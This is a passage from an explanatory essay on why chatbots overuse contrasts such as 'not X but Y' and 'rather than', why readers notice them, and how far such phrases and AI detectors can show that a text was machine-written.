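However, models given the same requests can use these phrases at very different rates. In answer to the same Chinese requests, the 12 open checkpoints that Peng and colleagues tested used *bushi X, ershi Y* at most 1.41 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, while the commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times. Given identical instructions to write research papers, GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" many times as often as GPT-4o. In published papers, "rather than" was more common in 2026 than in 2019 but "instead of" was rarer, which would be odd if the papers simply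 had more distinctions to make.

The questions might explain why the models made more necessary corrections, meaning those the context calls for, but they can't easily explain the extra optional ones. Peng and colleagues classed 52.8% of the models' uses as optional, compared with 33.3% of people's. Combined with the overall rates, these shares suggest that the commercial models made necessary corrections about two to seven times as often as people did, and optional ones about four to fifteen times as often. These estimates are rough, because the labelled uses were a selected sample and the shares are averages across the five models.

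Researchers could test this by having people answer the same requests. If people used as many negative parallelisms as the models, there would be little overuse to explain. If the models still used more, questions could still have contributed during training. Raters may have rewarded corrections in answers that needed them, and the models may then have started using the same construction when there was nothing to correct.

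## Why do readers notice the phrases and take them for marks of a machine?

A denial suggests that somebody might believe the thing denied. If a colleague says out of nowhere "My wife is not pregnant", the listener wonders who thought she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), which discusses this sentence, says that people typically use negation to deny something that a relevant person has claimed or at least considered. "The whale is not a fish" is therefore easier to understand than "The whale is not a bird", since people might mistake a whale for a fish.

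The effect shows up in reading times. Albu, Tsaregorodtseva and Kaup (2021), in *Contrary to Expectations*, describe an earlier experiment in which people read, as part of a story, that a couch was or wasn't black. The negative sentence was as easy to process as the positive one if the story had already mentioned a choice between a dark couch and a lighter one, but harder if it had mentioned only the choice of material.

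In their own experiments, people took longer over "John hasn't eaten the soup" than over "John has eaten the soup". The difference remained when "Contrary to expectations" was put in front, but disappeared when a longer story said that John's parents had expected him to eat the soup, or when the short phrase appeared within a longer story. These experiments used plain negative sentences and measured difficulty, not irritation. In a negative parallelism, the positive half follows at once and may make up for some of the delay.

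The Chinese essay *AI 满篇的“不是……而是……”，我开始不敢写了* (Huxiu, 2026), whose title means roughly "AI fills its pages with 'not … but …', and now I'm afraid to write it", describes the habit of denying things nobody has suggested as "hunting for enemies in a void". In one of its examples, a tired user asks whether skipping the gym will make them lose muscle, and the chatbot replies that they aren't lazy, their body needs rest, although the user had never felt lazy. The essay describes such answers as preachy because the chatbot assumes the user has a thought and then corrects it.

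### Sorting the corrections

Peng and colleagues turned this complaint into a decision tree for *bushi X, ershi Y*. Annotators work through six questions in order and stop at the first one that decides the sentence's label. The table applies the questions to invented answers about a loaf that didn't rise, most of which contain the sentence "The problem isn't the yeast, it's the cold kitchen". The last column shows how many of 307 uses by commercial models ended at each point.

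| Question | Outcome | Invented example | Model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it false or contradictory? | If yes, defective | The yeast had in fact expired. | 2 |
| Does it give someone a view they don't hold? | If yes, defective | The answer says that the user blamed the yeast, but the user didn't. | 2 |
| Does it mislead or confuse the reader in another way? | If yes, defective | The user asked how to store yeast, and the answer swaps in a different question. | 0 |
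| Can Y replace X? | If no, optional | "The loaf isn't dense, it's homemade." | 2 |
| Did the context give a reason to reject X? | If no, optional | The user asked only why the loaf was flat. | 74 |
| Does rejecting X add anything? | If no, optional | The answer has already ruled out the yeast. | 86 |
| All six tests passed | Needed | The user bought fresh yeast and the next loaf was flat too. | 141 |

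Only 1.3% of the models' uses were defective, but 52.8% were optional, compared with 33.3% of people's. Most of that gap came from models correcting ideas that nothing in the context had suggested. People repeated a finished correction nearly as often as models did (21.2% compared with 28.0%).

The human figures come from only 33 uses, so by chance alone the true optional share could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. A different AI system labelled these uses, and nobody reviewed its labels as the team had reviewed those for the models. The finer distinctions are also hard to draw. Two people independently sorted 100 of the models' uses among the seven endpoints and agreed on only 66.

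The phrase's position in an answer gives a clue to why models repeat themselves. Half of the needed corrections came in the first 34% of the answer, while half of the repetitive ones came in the last 14%. About a third of the repetitive ones followed a phrase that announces a summary. Many appear to be closing lines that restate the answer as a contrast.

### Two readers and a thousand sentences

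Peng and colleagues did not ask whether readers mind optional uses, but Zamaraeva and colleagues studied annoyance at "rather than" in English research papers. Two team members labelled 1,000 uses. They saw the sentences before and after each use but did not know which paper or year it came from. Their instructions were to mark a use as annoying if it annoyed them, with "no need to work out why".

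One annotator had five years of research experience after a doctorate and the other had 17. The junior annotator found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and the senior one 8.3%. Of the 248 uses from 2019, four annoyed the junior annotator and none annoyed the senior one.

Both were authors of the paper and expected this result. Hiding each passage's source kept them from applying that expectation to particular papers, but the topic or style may still have revealed the passage's period. The instructions also included an invented example of an annoying sentence, about producing reliable results "rather than inaccurate, unreliable ones", and this example may have taught them what to look for.

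The two annotators rarely agreed on which uses were annoying. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the readable passages, the junior annotator marked 91 uses and the senior one 66, but they agreed on only 19. Independent choices would have produced about six matches, so they shared some taste, though not much. Each agreed more with their own earlier judgements than with the other's. When the team showed them 80 sentences again without telling them, one gave the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%.

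Even so, a reader of a whole paper has a good chance of meeting an annoying use. Let p be the probability that a single use annoys a given reader. The probability that it doesn't is 1 − p, and the probability that none of a paper's k uses does is (1 − p)^k, if each use is independent of the others. The probability of at least one annoying use is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Uses in the paper | Junior annotator (p = 11.5%) | Senior annotator (p = 8.3%) |
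|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8% |
| 6 (the median in 2026) | 52% | 41% |
| 8 (the mean in 2026) | 62% | 50% |
| 20 | 91% | 82% |

Zamaraeva's team applied the formula to each paper's count and averaged the results. They estimated that 51% of the 2026 papers contain at least one use that would annoy the junior annotator, and 42% contain at least one that would annoy the senior annotator. For the junior annotator, the 2019 estimate was about 1%, because papers then used the phrase less than once on average and those uses were rarely annoying.

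Nobody read the papers in full to check these estimates. The estimate for the senior annotator is probably too high, because the uses they found annoying tended to come from the same papers and so affected fewer papers than the formula assumes. The junior annotator's labels showed no clear clustering.

### What made a use annoying

Annoying uses tended to praise one alternative and disparage the other, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". GPT-6 Sol rated how favourably each passage presented the two alternatives, on a scale from −2 to +2, without seeing the annotators' labels. The chosen alternative scored on average 2.2 points higher than the rejected one in uses that annoyed the junior annotator, and 0.9 points higher in uses that annotator accepted. For the senior annotator, the gaps were 1.6 and 0.9 points. Claude rated a sample of the same passages and found a similar difference.

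Part of the difference came from sentences that treat the rejected alternative as the better one, such as one that calls a design "diagnostic rather than a complete simulation of deployment". About a fifth of the acceptable uses were of this kind, but few of the annoying ones were. Without these sentences, the difference was smaller but remained for both annotators.

Some annoying uses rejected a straw man, which the team defined as something that no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend. One example that annoyed both annotators is "this is counted rather than assumed", since no researcher would admit to assuming a number they could count. To keep judgements of annoyance separate from judgements of straw men, the team compared each annotator's annoyance with the straw men that other people had identified. Those people saw straw men more than twice as often in the annoying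 uses as in the acceptable ones, but their standards were very different. One person labelled 7 of the same 151 sentences as straw men, while another labelled 42.

Disavowals were also annoying, although they don't usually disparage anything. In "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", the writer rejects a stronger claim that perhaps nobody made. The team looked for disavowals in a later set of uses from 2019, 2026 and GPT-written text, which the same two people had labelled.

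| Annotator | Disavowals that annoyed | Other uses that annoyed |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 52% | 9% |
| Senior | 21% | 5% |

In the two later sets, none of the 90 uses from 2019 was a disavowal, compared with about one in ten of the uses from 2026. Disavowals could also explain why revising a paper made Claude's prose more irritating. The junior annotator found 10% of the uses in Claude's first drafts annoying and 23% of those in its revisions, and most of that increase disappeared once the team accounted for disavowals. The senior annotator had not yet labelled that set. The team came up with the category after reading annotated sentences, so the category needs to be tested on new readers.

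### From annoying to artificial

Annoyance at a phrase and suspicion that a machine wrote it can occur separately. To check whether suspicion explained their annoyance, the two annotators guessed whether a person or a model had written short passages, most of them taken from outside the text they had labelled. The junior annotator's annoyance was unrelated to these guesses, and the senior annotator's was weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.2.

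The phrase "rather than" itself seems to raise suspicion. Two doctoral students on the team, who did not know what the rest of the team expected, judged 303 passages. Some contained "rather than", and others came from the same papers but had no such contrast. The table shows how often each student thought a model had probably written the passage.

| Source of the passage | First-year student, with phrase | First-year student, without | Second-year student, with phrase | Second-year student, without |
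|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2019 | 41% | 21% | 24% | 11% |
| Papers from 2026 | 48% | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Papers written by GPT models | 37% | 22% | 43% | 22% |

The two students suspected passages with the phrase about twice as often as passages without it, even in papers from 2019, although neither could tell GPT's papers from the 2019 ones. The passages were not matched to differ only in the phrase, so something else about them may have contributed. For example, a passage that draws a contrast may be more argumentative.

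### How the marker spread

Zamaraeva and colleagues report that, after labelling hundreds of sentences, their junior annotator began to notice patterns that had not stood out before, such as contrasts between two abstract near-opposites. They connect this with the *frequency illusion*, in which people who have just noticed something start to think it is everywhere, but in this case the patterns really were more common.

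Other people's lists can teach a reader the pattern much faster. Volunteers in a Wikipedia project called AI Cleanup have tracked machine-written text in the encyclopedia since late 2023, according to The Decoder. They wrote Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* to help editors find it. The guide has grown to nearly 15,000 words, by the count in Beutler Ink's *How to Spot AI Writing, According to Wikipedia*, and people soon used it for other purposes:

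- In August 2025, Fast Company (2025) recommended it to general readers, mentioning negative parallelisms among the signs.
- In September, Hicks (2025), in *LLM writing is shallow and superficial*, copied out the part on language and tone so that undergraduates could use it to improve their own essays.
- In November, the University of Calgary (2025) passed on some of its phrases, while discouraging the use of detection software because of false positives.

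In a passage that FlowingData quotes, the editors warned that they were describing text on Wikipedia and that their list was "not a ban on certain words". But a reader can easily remember the list and forget the warning. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* lists negative parallel structures among signs that have become "widely accepted across the internet", separately from the features that Alex Reinhart and colleagues measured.

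Journalists then began to report on the phrase "it's not just X, it's Y". Fortune reports that Barron's counted its uses in company documents and gave examples from companies including Coca-Cola, Microsoft and Schwab. Schwab replied that its sentence was "100% human-generated". In academic publishing, Zamaraeva's team saw peer reviewers cite contrastive phrasing as a sign of declining quality.

Once writers expect such suspicion, they start to avoid the phrases. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy at the Poynter Institute and has always liked em dashes, told the Reuters Institute that every one now makes him worry that readers will suspect AI. The Huxiu essay reports that Marc Randolph, a co-founder of Netflix, announced that he planned to remove "not X, but Y" from his own writing. It also describes the novelist Laura Brooke Robson, who avoids the pattern and leaves in some faulty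 sentences and misspellings.

The Chinese complaint is partly independent of the English one. Its examples come from Chinese chatbot answers, and the essay jokingly calls *bushi X, ershi Y*, dashes, lists of three and a stock phrase of comfort AI's "four great classics", after the four most famous Chinese novels. But the essay also discusses the Atlantic article by Oremus and lists a Reddit thread among its sources. Chinese readers may have noticed the habit on their own but learned from English speakers to treat it as a mark of AI.

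### Is overexposure the whole problem?

An OpenAI employee who posts online as roon has argued that the prose is fine and people are tired of it because they see too much of it. That would explain why a figure of speech that readers admire in Shakespeare irritates them in a chatbot's answer. It also fits the finding that most individual uses are harmless. About 82% of the 2026 uses in the first experiment annoyed neither annotator.

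The direct evidence that exposure matters is mixed. The junior annotator felt that the phrase became more annoying as the work went on, and found 17.9% of 2026 uses annoying in a later session, up from 11.5%. But the senior annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0% over the same period, and the junior annotator's rate did not rise steadily within the first set of 1,000. A use was also no more likely to annoy when another "rather than" appeared in the few sentences on the screen.

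The uses from 2019 are stronger evidence against roon's view. The annotators saw them mixed in random order with the uses from 2026, so they were equally tired of the phrase when they judged both. If tiredness were the only cause, the 2019 uses should have annoyed them about as often as the 2026 ones, but they almost never did. Claude's papers provide similar evidence. The revisions annoyed the junior annotator more than the first drafts did, even after the team adjusted for how many uses the annotator had already seen.

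After months of reading chatbots, the annotators could still have learned to dislike the particular contrasts that models use most, and the 2019 papers may contain few of those. In that case exposure and content would both matter. Readers also see these contrasts too often partly because so many of them are optional. If developers halved the number of *bushi X, ershi Y* constructions without regard to context, readers would see fewer, but about half of the rest would still be unnecessary.

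Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest varying how many uses people read before they start judging sentences. If those sentences included both needed and optional corrections, the experiment could also test roon's view, because overexposure alone should make both kinds more annoying by about the same amount.

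## How good is a stock phrase as evidence that a machine wrote a text?

A stock phrase is good evidence only if models use it much more often than people do, so one "rather than" in a research paper is weak evidence. Several close together would have been strong evidence in 2019 but are much weaker evidence in 2026. But a single instance of leaked chatbot text, such as "as I am an AI language model", nearly proves that part of the text came from a chatbot.

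### One sighting

Bayes' rule shows how much a phrase should change a reader's mind. It works with odds, so a 20% suspicion becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25:

odds after = odds before × P(phrase | machine) / P(phrase | person)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Zamaraeva and colleagues found "rather than" in 60 of 200 papers from 2019 and in all 200 papers that GPT-6 Sol wrote from the same titles and abstracts. The ratio is 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3. If a reader began with a 20% suspicion that a machine wrote the paper, finding the phrase raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.83, a probability of about 45%, so the reader should still think that a person probably wrote it.

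The result depends heavily on which model and which human writers the reader has in mind.

| Possible machine author | Possible human authors | Machine papers with the phrase | Human papers with the phrase | Likelihood ratio | A 20% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Authors in 2019 | 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 45% |
| GPT-4o | Authors in 2019 | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Authors in 2026 | 100% | 94% | 1.07 | 21% |

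Finding "rather than" in a paper makes GPT-4o a less likely author, mainly because its papers were only a third as long and had less room for the phrase. In 2026 the phrase is almost useless as evidence, since nearly every paper contains it. Its absence is more informative, because a full-length paper without it is very unlikely to be an unedited draft by GPT-6 Sol.

### Several uses close together

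Counting the uses gives much more information. If they occur independently at a steady rate, the number in 1,000 words follows a Poisson distribution. The likelihood ratio for k uses is then

(m / h)^k × exp(−(m − h))

where m is the machine's rate per 1,000 words and h is the human rate. GPT-6 Sol's rate was 1.98 and that of the 2019 authors was 0.11, so three uses in 1,000 words give 18³ × exp(−1.87), or about 900 to 1 in favour of the machine. A 20% suspicion would rise to 99.6%.

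That figure is far too high, partly because writers differ in how often they use the phrase. If every author in 2019 had used it at the same rate, about 45% of that year's papers should have contained it, after allowing for differences in length. Only 36% did, so some authors must have used it repeatedly while most never did. Suppose that 5% of authors used it once per 1,000 words and the rest used it rarely enough to keep the average at 0.11. Three uses would then favour the machine by only about 58 to 1, because they could easily come from one of the heavy users.

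The human rate has also changed. Authors in 2026 used the phrase an average of 1.06 times per 1,000 words, while GPT-6 Sol used it 2.24 times when it worked from their abstracts. The table shows the likelihood ratio in each case. A ratio below 1 is evidence that a human wrote the text.

| Uses in 1,000 words | 2019 authors, all alike | 2019 authors, 5% heavy users | 2026 authors, all alike |
|---|---|---|---|
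| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 900 | 58 | 2.9 |

Models probably helped to write many of the 2026 papers, so the rate for authors who didn't use a model may be lower than 1.06. Nobody knows the rate for those authors, which an accuser would need.

Multiplying the ratios for several markers, such as a "rather than", a list of three and an em dash, is valid only if the markers occur independently within each kind of text. A person who writes formal, argumentative prose may well use all three, and multiplying would then count one habit three times.

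### How well readers do

Most people can hardly tell machine text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, summarises earlier experiments. In six of them, 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers trained people, which raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people rated news texts and gave human and machine writing almost the same average scores.

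*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that readers recognised 43% of the posts that a model had altered, but also suspected 22% of the posts that people had written unaided. Such a reader's suspicion therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, lower than that of a single "rather than" in the comparison with 2019.

People who often use chatbots for writing are much better at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a person or a machine. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro wrote the other half, using the same titles and subtitles. In the first batch of 60, four readers who never used chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the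 machine articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written. Five frequent users, without any training or feedback, flagged 93% and about 4%, a likelihood ratio of more than 20.

The majority vote of those five readers was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, a machine-written one that most of them judged to be human. It was right about every article that o1-pro had written under instructions to avoid the cues the readers had listed.

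Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader by chance, then recruited four more with similar experience, who all did well on the first batch too. Luck is unlikely to explain this, but the five were not equally reliable later. One took contractions and slang for signs of a human author and caught only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 disguised ones. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. A single expert's opinion is therefore much weaker evidence than the vote of all five.

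The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure, such as "not only … but also", "it's not just this, it's this" and lists of three, in 36%. They also noticed faultless grammar, a lack of humour or surprise, and quotations that sounded just like the surrounding article. Inexperienced readers tended to suspect any fancy word, while the experts knew which words the models overused. But stock words misled the experts too. When they wrongly identified a human article as machine-written, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

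More recent tests also show large differences between readers. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one well-informed reader correctly judged whether Claude or the original authors had written 108 of 120 research paper introductions. The reader mistook six machine introductions for human ones and six human introductions for machine ones. Five university admissions officers did less well in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). Given one machine essay and one human essay, they would rate the machine's as more suspicious about 70% of the time. That figure is approximate because the researchers had to rely on detection software to identify the machine essays.

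Popular rules for spotting AI writing don't seem to help, though the numbers behind this are small. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers tried to tell machine translations from human ones. They relied on "folk theories", such as the idea that em dashes are a classic sign of AI, in 5 of 17 correct guesses and 5 of 13 wrong ones.

### What automatic detectors add

Detection software can use many more features of a text than a reader can, so it doesn't have to rely on a single phrase. Pangram uses a neural network trained to tell machine text from human text, while GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies across a text.

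The research organisation Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages that 99 authors had written before 2022. It also had three leading models write passages of about the same length, some from a short prompt and some in imitation of a particular author, based on five samples of that author's work.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
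|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

Even with zero errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could be about 0.6%. It could be higher still, because passages by the same author are not independent. A larger test suggests that the rate can be far lower. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should have contained no machine text.

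Small error rates add up when one person submits several texts. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on applications to a master's programme, each with five essays. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, neither GPTZero, at high confidence, nor Pangram labelled more than 0.3% of essays "AI". But in the worst year, GPTZero flagged at least one essay by 1.4% of applicants. When the researchers also counted Pangram's "mixed" verdict, the share of applicants with a flagged essay rose as high as 11.9%. They found no sign that the software was more likely to wrongly flag international applicants or people who had taken an English test, a bias that earlier research had reported.

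How likely a text was to be machine-written before the test matters here too. A detector that catches 90% of machine essays and wrongly flags 0.3% of human ones has a likelihood ratio of 300. If models write one essay in five, nearly 99% of the essays it flags are machine-written. If they write one in a hundred, only about 75% are.

Other detectors are much worse. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. Even the commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth. Good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that Pangram and GPTZero gave different results for 118 of 1,000 news articles. For 108 of those, only Pangram flagged possible AI use.

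A correct flag may still mislead if a model only edited the text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts from 2013 to 2015 before and after light editing by a model. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%, though neither flagged any of the originals. More than 96% of full rewrites escaped both detectors after going through software that disguises machine text. Detectors are therefore most likely to miss people who deliberately hide their use of AI, and may flag someone who openly asked a model to tidy a paragraph.

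### Accusations that nobody can disprove

The distinction between writing and editing is central to the case of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. Ballard self-published it in February 2025, and Hachette released it in Britain that November. Readers had been complaining about the prose for months when the New York Times showed Hachette evidence of AI use. Hachette cancelled the American edition the next day, 19 March 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). That article gives May as the planned release date, while Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) gives April. Hachette also stopped selling the British edition.

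Pangram's test suggested that AI had generated 78% of the text. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that the newspaper's own analysis used several detectors and also pointed to gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and "an over-reliance on the rule of three". Ballard denies using AI and blames an editor for the passages: "My name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do." If that is true, the detector's result may have been correct even though the public was wrong to blame Ballard, since counting lists of three can't show who put them in the text.

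Similar accusations have spread through publishing. ifeng's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in WIRED, mentions a writer who had just won a short-story prize and another whose crime novel had attracted offers worth millions of dollars. Both deny the charge. Several companies now sell software that records an author's typing and revisions, but Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, points out that someone could retype a chatbot's text. In November 2026 another novelist, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, offered drafts, handwritten notes and research as evidence, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Such records make a denial more believable, but they can't rule out AI use.

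Suspicion can also do harm without a public accusation. The admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written. The marks were still lower after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether the software had classed them as AI-written. An applicant who happens to write like a chatbot may therefore lose marks, although the officers may have been reacting to some other weakness that the adjustment missed.

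### Should writers avoid the phrases?

Some writers already check their own work for signs of AI writing. In an essay in Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio describes how the writing assistant Grammarly marked 27 expressions in one section of the essay as likely to look machine-written. It rated "align with" as 43 times more likely to come from AI and recommended "corresponds" instead. Salvaggio then paid Pangram $20 to check a journal article before submitting it, despite knowing who had written it.

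Salvaggio's larger objection is that people need negative parallelism to reason, because they use it to reject a wrong answer on the way to a better one. If readers shame people for using it, writers may drop it even where their argument depends on it. The essay also warns that, with repeated testing, a detector that is right about 99.8% of papers could still lead to false accusations against up to 10% of college students. A student who submitted about 50 papers would face roughly that risk (1 − 0.998^50 = 9.5%) if the errors were independent.

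The objection is convincing when a reader needs the correction. "The fault is in the cable, not the router" may save someone from buying a router. It is weaker when a writer could cut the contrast without losing any of the argument. The essay offers no evidence that people have begun to reason less well. The best detectors rarely flag human prose, so a few genuine contrasts are unlikely to trigger them. The risk comes more from readers who judge a text by a single phrase, and from tools that encourage writers to worry about using one.

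The phrases are also weaker evidence because writers can remove them. Zamaraeva's team used Claude to draft parts of their paper and then removed ten uses of "rather than" that it had introduced. Anyone who knows the list can do the same, so a search for the phrases will catch careless users of chatbots, along with people who have always used them.

### Why markers stop working

A stock phrase's likelihood ratio changes as the models change. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, uses almost no em dashes, so a page full of them is now evidence that this model didn't write it. "Delve" has also become less common, and Zamaraeva and colleagues expect "rather than" to be a short-lived marker too. A reader who learned the signs in 2024 may therefore suspect the wrong texts in 2026.

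The ratio also falls when people adopt the models' habits, as Hiromu Yakura's findings on podcasts and academic talks suggest they do. Speech is better evidence of adoption than published text, because people can't paste a chatbot's answer into a conversation. But speakers may be reading from a script that a chatbot helped to write.

A 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* examined more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), variation in style dropped sharply when ChatGPT was released, and greater use of language models was followed by further declines in complexity. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) describes a similar loss of variety, strongest on Reddit and in academic writing. The texts could have become more alike because models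 wrote or edited some of them, so neither result shows that people picked up particular phrases.

Measures of variety can also go wrong. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws its author's earlier finding that ChatGPT narrowed the language of conservatives more than that of progressives. It reanalyses six million comments with a measure that doesn't depend on their length, and warns that other studies make some of the same choices as the original. That doesn't refute the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, which covered many other kinds of text. Recordings of unscripted conversation from before and after 2022 would better test whether people have adopted chatbots' phrases. If people now say "it's not just X, it's Y" more often when they talk to friends, the phrase has become weaker evidence that a machine wrote a text, because even a writer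 who has never used a chatbot could have picked it up.
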